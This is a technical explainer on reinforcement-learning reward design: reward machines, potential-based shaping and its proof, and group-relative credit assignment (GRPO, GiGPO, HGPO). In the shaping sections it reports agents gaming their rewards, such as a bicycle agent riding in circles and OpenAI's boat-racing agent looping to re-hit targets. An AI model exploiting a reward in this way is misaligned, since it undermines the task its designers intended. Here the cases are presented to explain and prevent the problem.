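A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on *regular* properties of the history, meaning properties that a device with a fixed, finite number of states can check by reading the history once from beginning to end. Examples are "A before B" and "coffee to the office without breaking a vase on the way". A machine can also contain loops, so it can reward an agent each time the agent completes a circuit.

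Finite-state machines cannot keep an unbounded count. Suppose the player should touch the left wall exactly as often as the right one, in a corridor of any length. The difference between the two counts can grow without limit, so no fixed number of states is enough. If the corridor has 40 cells, the difference stays between −40 and 40, so 81 states are enough.

Even a regular property may need a large machine. Engineers often write such tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the lava and eventually reach the door". Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that translating these statements into machines typically produces large machines that obscure the original task. They instead check the statements outside the machine and feed in the results as events, which keeps the machine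 small.

### Tasks with no Markovian reward

A designer cannot always avoid this by finding a Markovian reward for the original states. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markovian reward.

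One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, which makes four deterministic policies. Three are acceptable and the fourth is not. It can be put as a game in which the player passes two hooks, each with a key on it, and needs at least one key. A second key does no good or harm. The state shows which hook the player is at, but not what the player is carrying. Let the rewards at the first hook be *x₁* for taking the key and *x₀* for leaving it, and at the second hook *y₁* and *y₀*. If the three acceptable policies are to be equally good, then

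$$x_1 + y_1 = x_1 + y_0 = x_0 + y_1$$

The first equality gives *y₁* = *y₀* and the second gives *x₁* = *x₀*. Leaving both keys therefore earns as much as each of the other three policies, so any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal.

The designer could instead require only that every acceptable policy beat the unacceptable one. A reward of 1 per key would then work, with returns of 2 for taking both keys, 1 for taking either key alone and 0 for taking neither, but the agent would learn to take both. A two-state reward machine that rewards only the first key gives returns of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the three acceptable policies are equally good, as the designer wanted.

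Relaxing the requirement doesn't always help. Suppose two keys jam the lock, so that the player must take exactly one. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to *x₁* + *y₀* + *x₀* + *y₁*. The returns of the two unacceptable policies add up to the same amount, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a Markovian reward for a task or determine that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markovian rewards used together can characterize any set of deterministic policies.

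Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories instead of policies. If these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, every history *h* has a utility *u*(*h*), and the reward for a further step *t* can be the change it makes:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Such a reward always exists, but computing it generally requires a complete memory of the history. Bowling and colleagues add one more axiom, which holds exactly when a Markovian reward is enough, provided that the discount may differ from step to step. The utility of a step followed by a history is then

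$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

The task of taking at least one key passes this test. The designer sets a reward of 1 for taking a key and a discount of 0 after it, so nothing later counts. Even the more flexible kind of discount can't make the task of taking exactly one key pass. In that task, the player should take the second key if they left the first, and leave it otherwise. No discount between 0 and 1 can reverse the preference between taking and leaving the second key, so this task needs memory.

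### Learning the machine

A designer may not know the machine in advance. Rens and colleagues have the agent learn it with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm, using queries about which rewards follow particular sequences of observations. In their example, an agent that gets a treasure map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it receives rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. If it goes from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it receives 10, 0 and 0. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of machine states. But the agent has to carry out each sequence in an environment where its actions may not have the intended effect, and the method assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can restart at any time. Nobody can confirm that the learned machine is correct, so the agent uses its current version until a reward contradicts it.

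This approach fails when rewards are noisy. Suppose that in the key-and-door game, taking the key and walking to the door earns a reward of 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the other. No ordinary machine fits both results. If the events include the choice of wall, a learner can attribute each loss to that game's pattern of walls and add machine states to match. Corazza and colleagues describe both failures, in which either no machine is consistent with the agent's experience or the learned machine grows enormously as it fits the noise.

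A *stochastic reward machine* outputs probability distributions over rewards instead of single numbers. The learning algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose expected outputs all lie within a known distance ε of the observed rewards. In two case studies, it did better than earlier methods and than averaging out the noise. It depends on the assumption that noise never hides the difference between two rewards.

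The key-and-door game violates that assumption. The reward can be 0 or 1 whether or not the agent has the key, so ε is 0.5. A machine with a single state and an expected reward of 0.5 at the door is within 0.5 of both rewards, so the algorithm would never find a contradiction or discover that the key matters. It would discover this if the reward were between 0.8 and 1 with the key and between 0 and 0.2 without it.

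The agent can also detect events incorrectly. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) uses a language model to write the machine from a task description and a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to detect the events. Because the vision-language model makes mistakes, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state. Suppose the model reports a key 90% of the time when the player has taken it and 20% of the time when the player hasn't. After one such report, the probability of *u₁* is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and the expected reward at the door is about 0.75. In tests on grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world, the method had higher success rates than other methods that base rewards on vision-language models. It needs some correctly labelled examples to estimate the error rates.

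### Learned memory and partial rewards

A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from step to step and learns what to store in them, so it doesn't need a list of events. However, it must learn this using the same sparse reward it uses to learn everything else.

Malegaonkar and colleagues compared five networks with memory on tasks that require it. In one task, the agent had to find an object near the start and choose the matching branch at a distant junction, while seeing only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid. Three of the networks (GRU, LSTM and RetNet) chose correctly 49 to 50% of the time, no better than chance. With a bonus for exploring, their success rates rose by 42 to 48 percentage points. These networks could remember the object, but without the bonus the agents hadn't learned to go and look at it.

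No network was best on every task. In a second task, the agent had to discover an invisible path by trial and error and remember it each time a wrong step sent it back to the start. With the same bonus, GRU and LSTM succeeded less than 20% of the time, while GatedDeltaNet succeeded 63%. In another task, GRU and LSTM learned to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, but RetNet did not.

Another approach is to reward partial progress through the sequence. *MDP Playground* has an option that gives a reward of *i*/*n* when the agent has completed the first *i* states of an *n*-state sequence, so a three-state sequence yields 1/3 after the first state and 2/3 after the second. This made training smoother and more consistent from run to run. But when Rajan and colleagues switched the option off to test what the agents had learned, the agents did less well than expected, and with longer sequences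 more of the runs had learned nothing. They suggest this was probably because the agents still couldn't observe the whole sequence. Agents can also collect partial rewards without ever finishing the sequence. If the environment allows it, an agent that moves back and forth between the first two states of a three-state sequence collects 1 every two steps. Potential-based shaping prevents this by making the added rewards cancel out.

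The behavior that earns an extra reward matters more than how often the reward comes. In the invisible-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave some agents a small reward for each step forward along the path, which they could only follow by remembering it. Other agents got an equally frequent but much smaller reward for stepping on squares they had already visited. None of the agents in this comparison had the exploration bonus.

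| Network | Success, final reward only | Success, with rewards for progress | Success, with rewards for revisiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 3% |
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 2% |
| No memory | 6% | 5% | 1% |

The rewards for revisiting squares were too small to change the best policy, yet agents trained with them did worse than agents that received only the final reward.

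## Reward shaping and when it keeps the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and wasn't penalized on the other half.

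*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to the task's own to speed up learning. If the task's reward is *R* and the added reward is *F*, the agent trains on *R* + *F*. The bicycle agent circled because its objective had changed, not because of estimator bias.

### A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a track of four positions and a goal beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, and the last move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move between positions toward the goal. Each of these forward moves now gives 2, while a backward move still gives −1. The table also shows what happens if the designer subtracts 3 for every backward move.

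| Behaviour | Task reward alone | Bonus of 3 forward | Bonus of 3 forward, −3 backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Each detour (one step back, one forward) | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| To the goal with 200 detours | −303 | 306 | −294 |

With the bonus alone, another detour always increases the total reward, so an agent with unlimited time and no discounting should never reach the goal. With the penalty added, a detour reduces the total reward by exactly as much as it did in the original task.

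A discount factor can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the best policy is still to ride straight to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 501 and 106, so going back and forth is better.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe in general. The designer gives every state a score Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and rewards each move by the change in potential:

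$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same policies are optimal with and without these added rewards. This holds even if the potential is a poor guide to the task. On the bicycle track, the bonus and penalty of 3 correspond to potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four positions, and 0 for the goal.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards from step *t* to the last step, *T*, after which the episode is in its end state, *s*_(*T*+1):

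$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{T-t+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The agent receives the potential of each state in between when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Both amounts carry the same power of γ, so they cancel. If the end state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*sₜ*) is left. The agent is already in *sₜ* when it chooses its next action, so no choice can affect this term. For every policy π, therefore,

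$$Q'^{\,\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\,\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where the prime marks the values with shaping. Subtracting one from the other shows that all the advantages stay the same. Klassen points out that a near-optimal policy therefore remains near-optimal, since it falls short of the best policy by the same amount as before.

### In what sense no other form is safe

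Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If *F* doesn't have this form, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, every policy that is optimal with *F* is suboptimal without it.

Without discounting, a potential exists exactly when the added rewards have the same total along every route between the same two states. Suppose they total 0.5 on one route and 0.2 on another. If the task's own reward is 0.1 higher on the second route, the agent should take the second, but the added rewards make the first route's overall total 0.2 higher and so change the best policy.

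This argument works only if the task can be chosen after *F* is known. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* make this assumption explicit for the transition probabilities. In a known task, a bonus that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a bonus of 0.2 for taking the key in the key-and-door game isn't potential-based, because the 0.2 is never subtracted again, but taking the key is still better by 1.1 to 0.1. Suppose instead that the key is bent, and taking it lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4. The same bonus gives 0.6 for taking the key and 0.5 for leaving it, so the agent learns the wrong choice. A designer can use a plain bonus if they already know which choice is right, but otherwise they need a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and* (2022) extends the theorem by working out, for each task, the full set of reward transformations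 that preserve its optimal policies.

### The end of the episode and the discount factor

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, however the episode ends. (Without discounting, any other constant also works, because it adds the same amount to every episode.) A potential of 1 for every state reached without the key gives the same bonus as the earlier reward of 1 for walking past it, but the player loses that bonus when the game ends. Leaving the key is then worth 0.1, as in the original task. If the program stops at the door without subtracting the bonus, leaving the key is worth 1.1 and is better than taking it. This can also happen when a time limit ends an episode in a state with a high potential.

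The shaping reward must also use the agent's discount factor. If the agent discounts by γ but the shaping reward is Φ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*), the potentials don't fully cancel, and each state the agent enters adds a surplus of (1 − γ)Φ(*s'*). With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 9, the surplus is 0.09 per step, which rewards the agent for lingering in states that the designer meant it to pass through.

### Choosing the potential

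The most useful potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which on the bicycle track is 97, 98, 99 and 100. A forward move then earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and so does the move into the goal. A backward move earns −2. An agent can now find the best policy by looking only at its next reward.

A designer who knew these values would have no need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues built theirs for a grid where each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. They assumed that the agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a state eight squares from the goal has a potential of −10. In a harder version the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded how many it had. If *t* is the estimated number of steps for going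 straight to the goal and *n* is the number of these five subgoals already achieved, the potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

With *t* = 40 and two flags collected, this gives −20.

### The key-and-door game with its chance of winning as the potential

In the key-and-door game, the potential can be the chance of winning given everything that has happened so far. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after the player takes the key, 0.1 after the player leaves it, and 0 once the game is over. With γ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

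| History | Choice at the start | Corridor | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, wins | +0.4 | 0 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Takes the key, loses | +0.4 | 0 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Leaves the key, wins | −0.4 | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Leaves the key, loses | −0.4 | 0 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.5 |

The agent receives the true advantage of its first choice as an immediate reward. The reward at the end is then the difference between the actual reward and its expected value, which averages zero with or without the key. Even one-step learning, which gave the key no credit when the state didn't record it, now finds the full gap of 0.8 between K and N, because the corridor is worth 0 either way. The program that computes the rewards must track whether the agent has the key, but the agent still doesn't need that information.

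The totals in the last column equal the result minus 0.5. For a plain policy gradient that multiplies every decision by the total, shaping therefore has the same effect as subtracting the baseline. Any further gain from shaping depends on how much later reward the agent counts towards each decision. The next table returns to the corridor with irrelevant wall choices and counts episodes by the same test as before.

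| Irrelevant choices | Whole total | Rewards from each decision onwards | Only the reward for the decision itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 40 | 64 | 24 | 1 |
| 100 | 157 | 57 | 1 |

The right-hand column depends on the potential being correct. Suppose the designer wrongly gives a potential of 0.3 to having the key and 0.6 to not having it. Taking the key now earns −0.2 and leaving it earns +0.1, so an agent that counts only immediate rewards learns to leave it. The theorem applies only to an agent that adds up all the rewards, which still learns to take the key. That agent receives another 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average at the end with the key and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 without it, which restores the totals of +0.4 and −0.4.

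Ignoring later rewards can still help when data are scarce. In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) trained an agent to move blocks on a simulated table according to written instructions. One of their potentials was the negative distance from the goal, and another favoured the actions in recorded demonstrations. Their agent learned from immediate rewards alone, although they acknowledged that the theorem applies only to total reward. It left the blocks an average of 3.60 block widths from their targets, compared with 5.57 for a policy gradient that used total reward and the same shaping. These figures are the best of three runs.

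Misra and colleagues also tried replacing the task's reward with the negative distance itself. Training failed to converge, and the average error was 8.36, worse than the 5.95 of an agent that stopped immediately. This isn't a clean test of the theorem, because the change removed both the cancellation and the reward for finishing.

### Potentials that depend on actions

A designer may want to recommend an action rather than a state. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed two ways to extend potentials to state-action pairs.

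*Look-ahead advice* adds γΦ(*s'*, *a'*) − Φ(*s*, *a*) to the reward, where *a'* is the agent's next action. Over an episode, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(*s*, *a*), which depends on the action the agent is choosing, so the learned values no longer rank the actions correctly. Suppose the potential is 0.4 for taking the key, −0.4 for leaving it, and zero everywhere else. The learned values are then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for taking the key and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 for leaving it, so the agent can't tell which action is better. The agent has to add the potential back to the learned values before choosing an action, which keeps the best policy unchanged.

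*Look-back advice*, which Misra and colleagues used for their demonstrations, compares the current pair with the previous one:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t,a_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

From step *t* onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(*s*_(*t*−1), *a*_(*t*−1)), provided that the potential of the last state-action pair is zero or the program subtracts it afterwards. This sum depends only on the previous state and action, so it doesn't change the ranking of the current actions and the agent needs no correction. In the key-and-door game, the agent receives 0.4 for taking the key and loses the 0.4 in the corridor. If the agent's state omits its previous action, it can't predict that loss, which then acts as noise.

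### Potentials that change during training

A program can also learn the potential while the agent trains. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that the best policy stays the same if the potential changes over time, in the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

where *t* and *t'* are the times at which the agent enters each state. The times matter because the agent must pay back the same potential it received. If it receives 0.2 on entering the corridor and the program then revises the corridor's potential to 0.5, the agent should still pay back 0.2. Charging it the new figure would add a penalty of 0.3 that nothing cancels.

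Shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's starting estimates, provided the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. This equivalence fails if the potential changes, because no single set of starting estimates can match every later version of the potential.

### Potentials that depend on the history

A history *h* can serve as a state in a larger task, so a potential Φ(*h*) cancels in the same way and leaves the best policy unchanged among all those that may use the history. This fixes the partial rewards for completing a three-state sequence, which an agent could otherwise collect endlessly by moving back and forth. If the potential is the fraction of the sequence completed, the agent gains 1/3 by going forward and loses 1/3 by going back.

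*Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) describes a method that learns a potential based on the agent's history. A person lists a series of subgoals, and the program learns one value for each number of subgoals reached so far, which it uses as the potential. With two subgoals it has only three values to learn, so the final reward quickly affects all of them. The program uses its updated values only from the next episode on, which keeps the potential fixed while the agent gains and later loses the shaping reward based on it. In two navigation tasks and a robot-arm task, the method learned faster than the alternatives tested, using subgoals from people who had no expertise in choosing them.

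Some bonuses based on history come with a weaker guarantee. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) trains agents to follow instructions such as putting one object next to another. The agent earns a bonus for each simpler subtask that seems relevant, such as going to the object, but only once per episode. The agent keeps these bonuses if it fails, but if it completes the whole instruction, the program subtracts them all at the end, adjusted for discounting.

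A success therefore earns the same return as in the original task, but a failure earns more. In a task without chance, the best policy stays the best if every failure earns less than the best success. With chance, that condition may not be enough. Suppose the key-and-door game gives a misguided bonus *b* for leaving the key and subtracts it after a win. Leaving the key is then worth 0.1 + 0.9*b*, which exceeds the 0.9 for taking it once *b* is above about 0.89. A potential of any size would have left the best policy unchanged, because the bonus would also have been subtracted after a loss.

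### Learning speed and behaviour during training

Shaping that keeps the best policy unchanged doesn't necessarily help the agent find it sooner. In policy gradient methods, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the true gradient stays the same and only the noise in its estimates can change.

Suppose the key lies behind ten left-or-right turns, a wrong turn ends the search, and the potential rises by 0.05 with each correct turn. An agent that adds up the whole episode's rewards gets a total of zero for every failed search, whether it went wrong at the first turn or the tenth, because the end of the episode subtracts all the reward it received for correct turns. A one-step learner that starts with estimates of zero gets 0.05 after its first correct turn, and its estimates don't yet include the later subtraction. It therefore starts to prefer the correct turn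 and reaches the key sooner than it would by chance.

Shaping guides this agent only because its estimates are still incomplete, and a bad potential misleads it for the same reason. If the designer has mistaken left for right, the agent will prefer wrong turns until it has learned enough about what follows each turn to correct the error. The theorem applies to finished policies, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave during training or what will result if training stops early.

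The agent's starting value estimates also matter. With γ = 0.99, staying in a state with a potential of −10 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1 per step, so an agent whose estimates start at zero may favor staying there for a while. Raising every potential except the end state's by 10 removes this reward and keeps the differences in potential between the other states the same.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on the size of the added rewards, which made those rewards easier to tune. This fits the theorem, since multiplying a potential by ten doesn't change the best policy the way multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten might.

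### Opponents and faulty task rewards

As stated, the theorem covers one agent in a fixed environment. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) uses potentials in a capture-the-flag game with an attacker and a defender. The guarantee holds if the opponent's policy is fixed, because the opponent is then part of the environment, but an opponent that adapts changes the best policy.

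Shaping also cannot fix a task whose own reward is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that scored players for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. Potential-based shaping would have removed the bicycle agent's incentive to circle, because that incentive came from a reward its designers had added. The boat agent's incentive came from the game's own score, so potential-based shaping would have kept circling as the best policy and might have helped the agent discover it sooner.

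## Using k-step state patterns to compare and reward decisions

A potential needs an estimate of how promising each state or history is, and stored episodes are an obvious source. A program can search these episodes for patterns that are common in wins and reward the agent for producing those patterns. It can also use patterns to compare each action only with others that followed the same recent history.

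### Patterns in recorded games

Bosc, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *A Pattern Mining Approach to Study Strategy Balance in RTS Games*, searched for patterns in 91,503 recorded games of *StarCraft II*, a real-time strategy game in which two players build bases and armies. They kept only the buildings that players chose in the first ten minutes of each game, and treated buildings from the same 30-second interval as simultaneous. They marked each building with a plus sign if the eventual winner built it and a minus sign if the loser did. A pattern is an ordered list of these signed buildings. Other buildings may come between the listed ones, so these patterns are looser than *k*-step state patterns, which include every state in a *k*-step window.

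Reversing all the signs in a pattern *s* gives its *dual*, in which the other player wins. The *balance* of a pattern is the share of its games that the plus side wins:

$$\text{balance}(s) = \frac{n(s)}{n(s) + n(\tilde{s})}$$

Here *n*(*s*) is the number of games that contain the pattern but not its dual *s̃*, and *n*(*s̃*) is the number that contain only the dual. A balance of 0.5 means the pattern favours neither side.

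One test concerned the bunker rush, in which a Terran player builds a bunker next to a Zerg opponent's base early in the game. Players complained about it, and a rule change in May 2012 strengthened the Zerg defence. Patterns with an early bunker had an average balance of 0.58 before the change and 0.51 after it. An earlier study by Bosc, Kaytoue and colleagues, *Strategic Pattern Discovery in RTS-games for E-Sport with Sequential Pattern Mining*, found bunker patterns with a balance above 0.61, including one in which the Zerg player had built a defence. In both cases an expert had told the researchers about the bunker rush, so the method only confirmed a known imbalance.

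Finding new winning strategies is harder because the search returns so many patterns. Games between two Zerg players alone gave 43,610 patterns. A pattern that has no effect and occurs in 40 games will still reach a balance of 0.65 or more about 4% of the time by chance. If all 43,610 patterns were like this, about 1,750 would look like winning strategies.

### Patterns that choose moves and patterns that pay rewards

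Bosc and colleagues used their patterns only to describe play, but Lock and Epstein, in *Learning and Applying Competitive Strategies*, used learned sequences to play. Their program watched other programs play lose tic-tac-toe, where the first player to get three in a row loses, and five men's morris, where players form lines of three to capture pieces. It stored runs of three or five moves from games that a player won or drew, and worked out what each run's starting boards had in common. One run in lose tic-tac-toe (X to square 1, O to square 3, X to square 7) had begun on six different boards, all with an X in the centre, an O in the bottom right corner and nothing in the other three corners. The program therefore recommended that run whenever it saw that arrangement.

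The program gave each run a weight, which it raised when the run's recommended move matched an expert program's and lowered when it didn't. During play, the runs that fitted the board voted on the next move. Against a perfect opponent at lose tic-tac-toe, a random player avoided losing 20.5% of the time and the program 82.0%. At five men's morris the figures were 0.2% and 57.8%. The program had stored about 12,200 runs for five men's morris, but only about 1,560 had enough weight to vote. The fact that a run came from a won or drawn game was therefore weak evidence that it was useful, and the comparison with an expert filtered out most of the runs.

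Okudo and Yamada turned sequences of subgoals into a training reward by learning a potential for each number of subgoals reached. They asked people for the sequences rather than mining them from wins. They also tested random subgoals, which shows how much the choice of sequence matters. In a grid of four rooms, agents needed 33 episodes to get their route below 50 steps with people's subgoals, 36 with random ones and 52 with none. About 65% of the random subgoals lay on an optimal route. For a robot arm that had to pick up a box, the final success rates were 67% with people's subgoals, 63% with none and 43% with random ones. Shaping keeps the optimal policy the same whatever the subgoals, but poor subgoals still slowed learning.

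| Work | Source of the sequences | What the program did with them | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosc and colleagues | Recorded human games | Measured whether strategies were fair | No |
| Lock and Epstein | Games between programs | Voted on the next move | No |
| Okudo and Yamada | Subgoals that people listed | Learned a potential for shaping | Yes |

### Accompanying a win without causing it

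Suppose a store of key-and-door episodes comes from many players, half of whom take the key. Players win 90% of the time with the key and 10% of the time without it. Of those who take the key, 80% then walk along the left wall, compared with 20% of those who leave it. The choice of wall has no effect on the door. But 80% of the players who walk along the left wall have the key, so episodes with the pattern "left wall, then door" end in a win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, compared with 26% for the right wall.

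A designer who trusted these figures might add a reward bonus of 0.24 for walking on the left, the amount by which that pattern exceeds the average. If the left side of the corridor were muddy and walking there reduced the player's reward by 0.2, the agent would still walk there. The bonus would have changed the objective, and storing more episodes would only make the designer more confident in the 74% figure.

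In *StarCraft II*, player skill could explain why some openings win more often. The earlier study included games in which only one player was from the top league, so any opening that strong players prefer would tend to win, even if it gave no advantage. Bosc and colleagues report a balance of 0.59 for a Protoss opening called "4 Gates" in games between two Protoss players. Their expert attributes this to the opening being easy and carrying little risk, but a preference for it among stronger players would produce the same number. Win rates also depend on how opponents respond, which can change as they adapt.

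In the key-and-door game, comparing only players who made the same choice about the key removes the false credit. Players who took the key win 90% of the time whether they are on the left or the right, and players who didn't take it win 10% of the time on either side. The comparison doesn't require knowing what the key does, but the window must be long enough to include the choice to take it or not.

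### GRPO and GiGPO

Several methods for training language-model agents use comparisons of this kind. They have the agent attempt the same task several times and measure each attempt against the others, so they don't need a second network to estimate values.

The simplest version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It follows from the definition of the advantage, *Q* − *V*. The return of one attempt is a noisy sample of *Q* for the actions in it. The average return of *N* attempts from the same start estimates *V* for that start. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation σ of the group's returns gives

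$$A(\tau_i) = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(\tau_j)}{\sigma}$$

where τᵢ is the *i*-th attempt. Dividing by σ makes rare results count for more. With four wins in eight attempts, a win gets +1 and a loss −1. With one win in eight, the win gets +2.65 and each loss −0.38. The key-and-door figures below leave out this division, so that they stay comparable with the true advantages of +0.4 and −0.4.

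GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. In the key-and-door game, taking the key gets its true advantage of +0.4 on average. Walking down the corridor and opening the door afterwards also get +0.4, although neither improves the player's chances. This happens because GRPO compares the return with the group's average at every step, and that average estimates the value of the starting state rather than the state the player has reached.

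Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a comparison at each step. It groups all the steps, across all the attempts, at which the agent was in the same state, and applies the same formula to the returns from those steps onwards. This works well when the agent returns to states it has already visited. Suppose an agent is in the same room at steps 3 and 9 and succeeds at step 12, with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95. The return is 10 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 6.3 from step 3 and 10 × 0.95³ ≈ 8.6 from step 9. GRPO would credit both actions equally, but GiGPO gives less credit to the action at step 3, which led back to the same room, than to the action at step 9, which led to the goal.

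In the key-and-door game, GiGPO's extra comparison changes nothing, because the door looks the same with and without the key. The group at the door contains both kinds of player, its average is 0.5, and a player with the key still gets +0.4 for opening the door. If the sign were on the door, players with and without the key would form separate groups, and opening the door would rightly get 0.

### HGPO's nested groups

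He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, call this problem *context inconsistency*. Their method, HGPO, compares each step with several groups, which match it on more and more of its recent history. A *k*-step context operator returns the current state and the *k* states before it, or the whole history if it is shorter than that:

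$$C_k(s_t) = (s_{t-k},\, s_{t-k+1},\, \dots,\, s_t)$$

Two steps belong to the same *k*-th group if their *k*-step contexts are identical. A group that matches on more history can only be a part of one that matches on less, so the groups are nested:

$$G_0 \supseteq G_1 \supseteq \dots \supseteq G_M$$

*M* is the largest *k* in use and also the number of past steps that the agent sees in its prompt. *G₀* is GiGPO's same-state group. HGPO computes an advantage *Aₖ* within each group by the formula above and takes a weighted average:

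$$A^H = \sum_{k=0}^{M} w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=0}^{M}(j+1)^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0 all groups count equally, and a larger α favours the closer matches. He and colleagues use α = 1.

At the door after K, with *M* = 2, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The groups that match on 0 or 1 preceding states, D and C-D, mix players with and without the key, so both give +0.4. The group that matches on 2 preceding states, K-C-D, contains only players with the key and gives 0. HGPO's average is (1/6 + 2/6) × 0.4 = 0.2, half the original error. In the corridor, only the same-state group is mixed, so the error shrinks to 0.4/6, or about 0.07.

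He and colleagues exclude any group whose advantage is zero from HGPO's average, which brings some of the error back. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and takes the key in four. There is a 66% chance that all four of those succeed. When they do, the K-C-D group correctly gives every member an advantage of 0, but HGPO discards the group. If the remaining groups take over its weight, the average credit for opening the door with the key rises from 0.2 to about 0.35.

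### How much harm the error does

He and colleagues argue that such errors can degrade training. For a plain policy gradient, the harm is smaller than one would expect from the figures. Suppose the player can open the door with either hand, and the choice makes no difference. After K, the same-state group gives both hands +0.4 on average. Equal pushes toward two equally likely actions cancel out, as they do with any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. All the groupings therefore give the correct average update at the door, which is zero, but they differ in noise. The table is for large groups, with the noise calculated as before and one parameter for the choice of hand.

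| Comparison at the door | Credit after K | Credit after N | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts (GRPO) | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0625 |
| Same state, D | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0625 |
| One preceding state, C-D | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0625 |
| Two preceding states, K-C-D | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| HGPO with α = 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0325 |

Matching on history improves the credit estimates mainly by removing noise from earlier decisions. The cancellation isn't exact in practice, because in a small group an action's own result shifts the average it is compared with, and because these methods limit how far each update can move the policy.

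### Bias and group size in HGPO's experiments

To measure the error, He and colleagues tracked what they call *Oracle* groups, whose steps share both the current state and the history in the prompt. During training, GRPO's and GiGPO's advantages both differed noticeably from the Oracle advantages, and GRPO's differed much more. Part of that gap must be sampling noise, since Oracle groups are small and their averages are uncertain. These averages are also biased when the deciding event happened before the history in the prompt begins.

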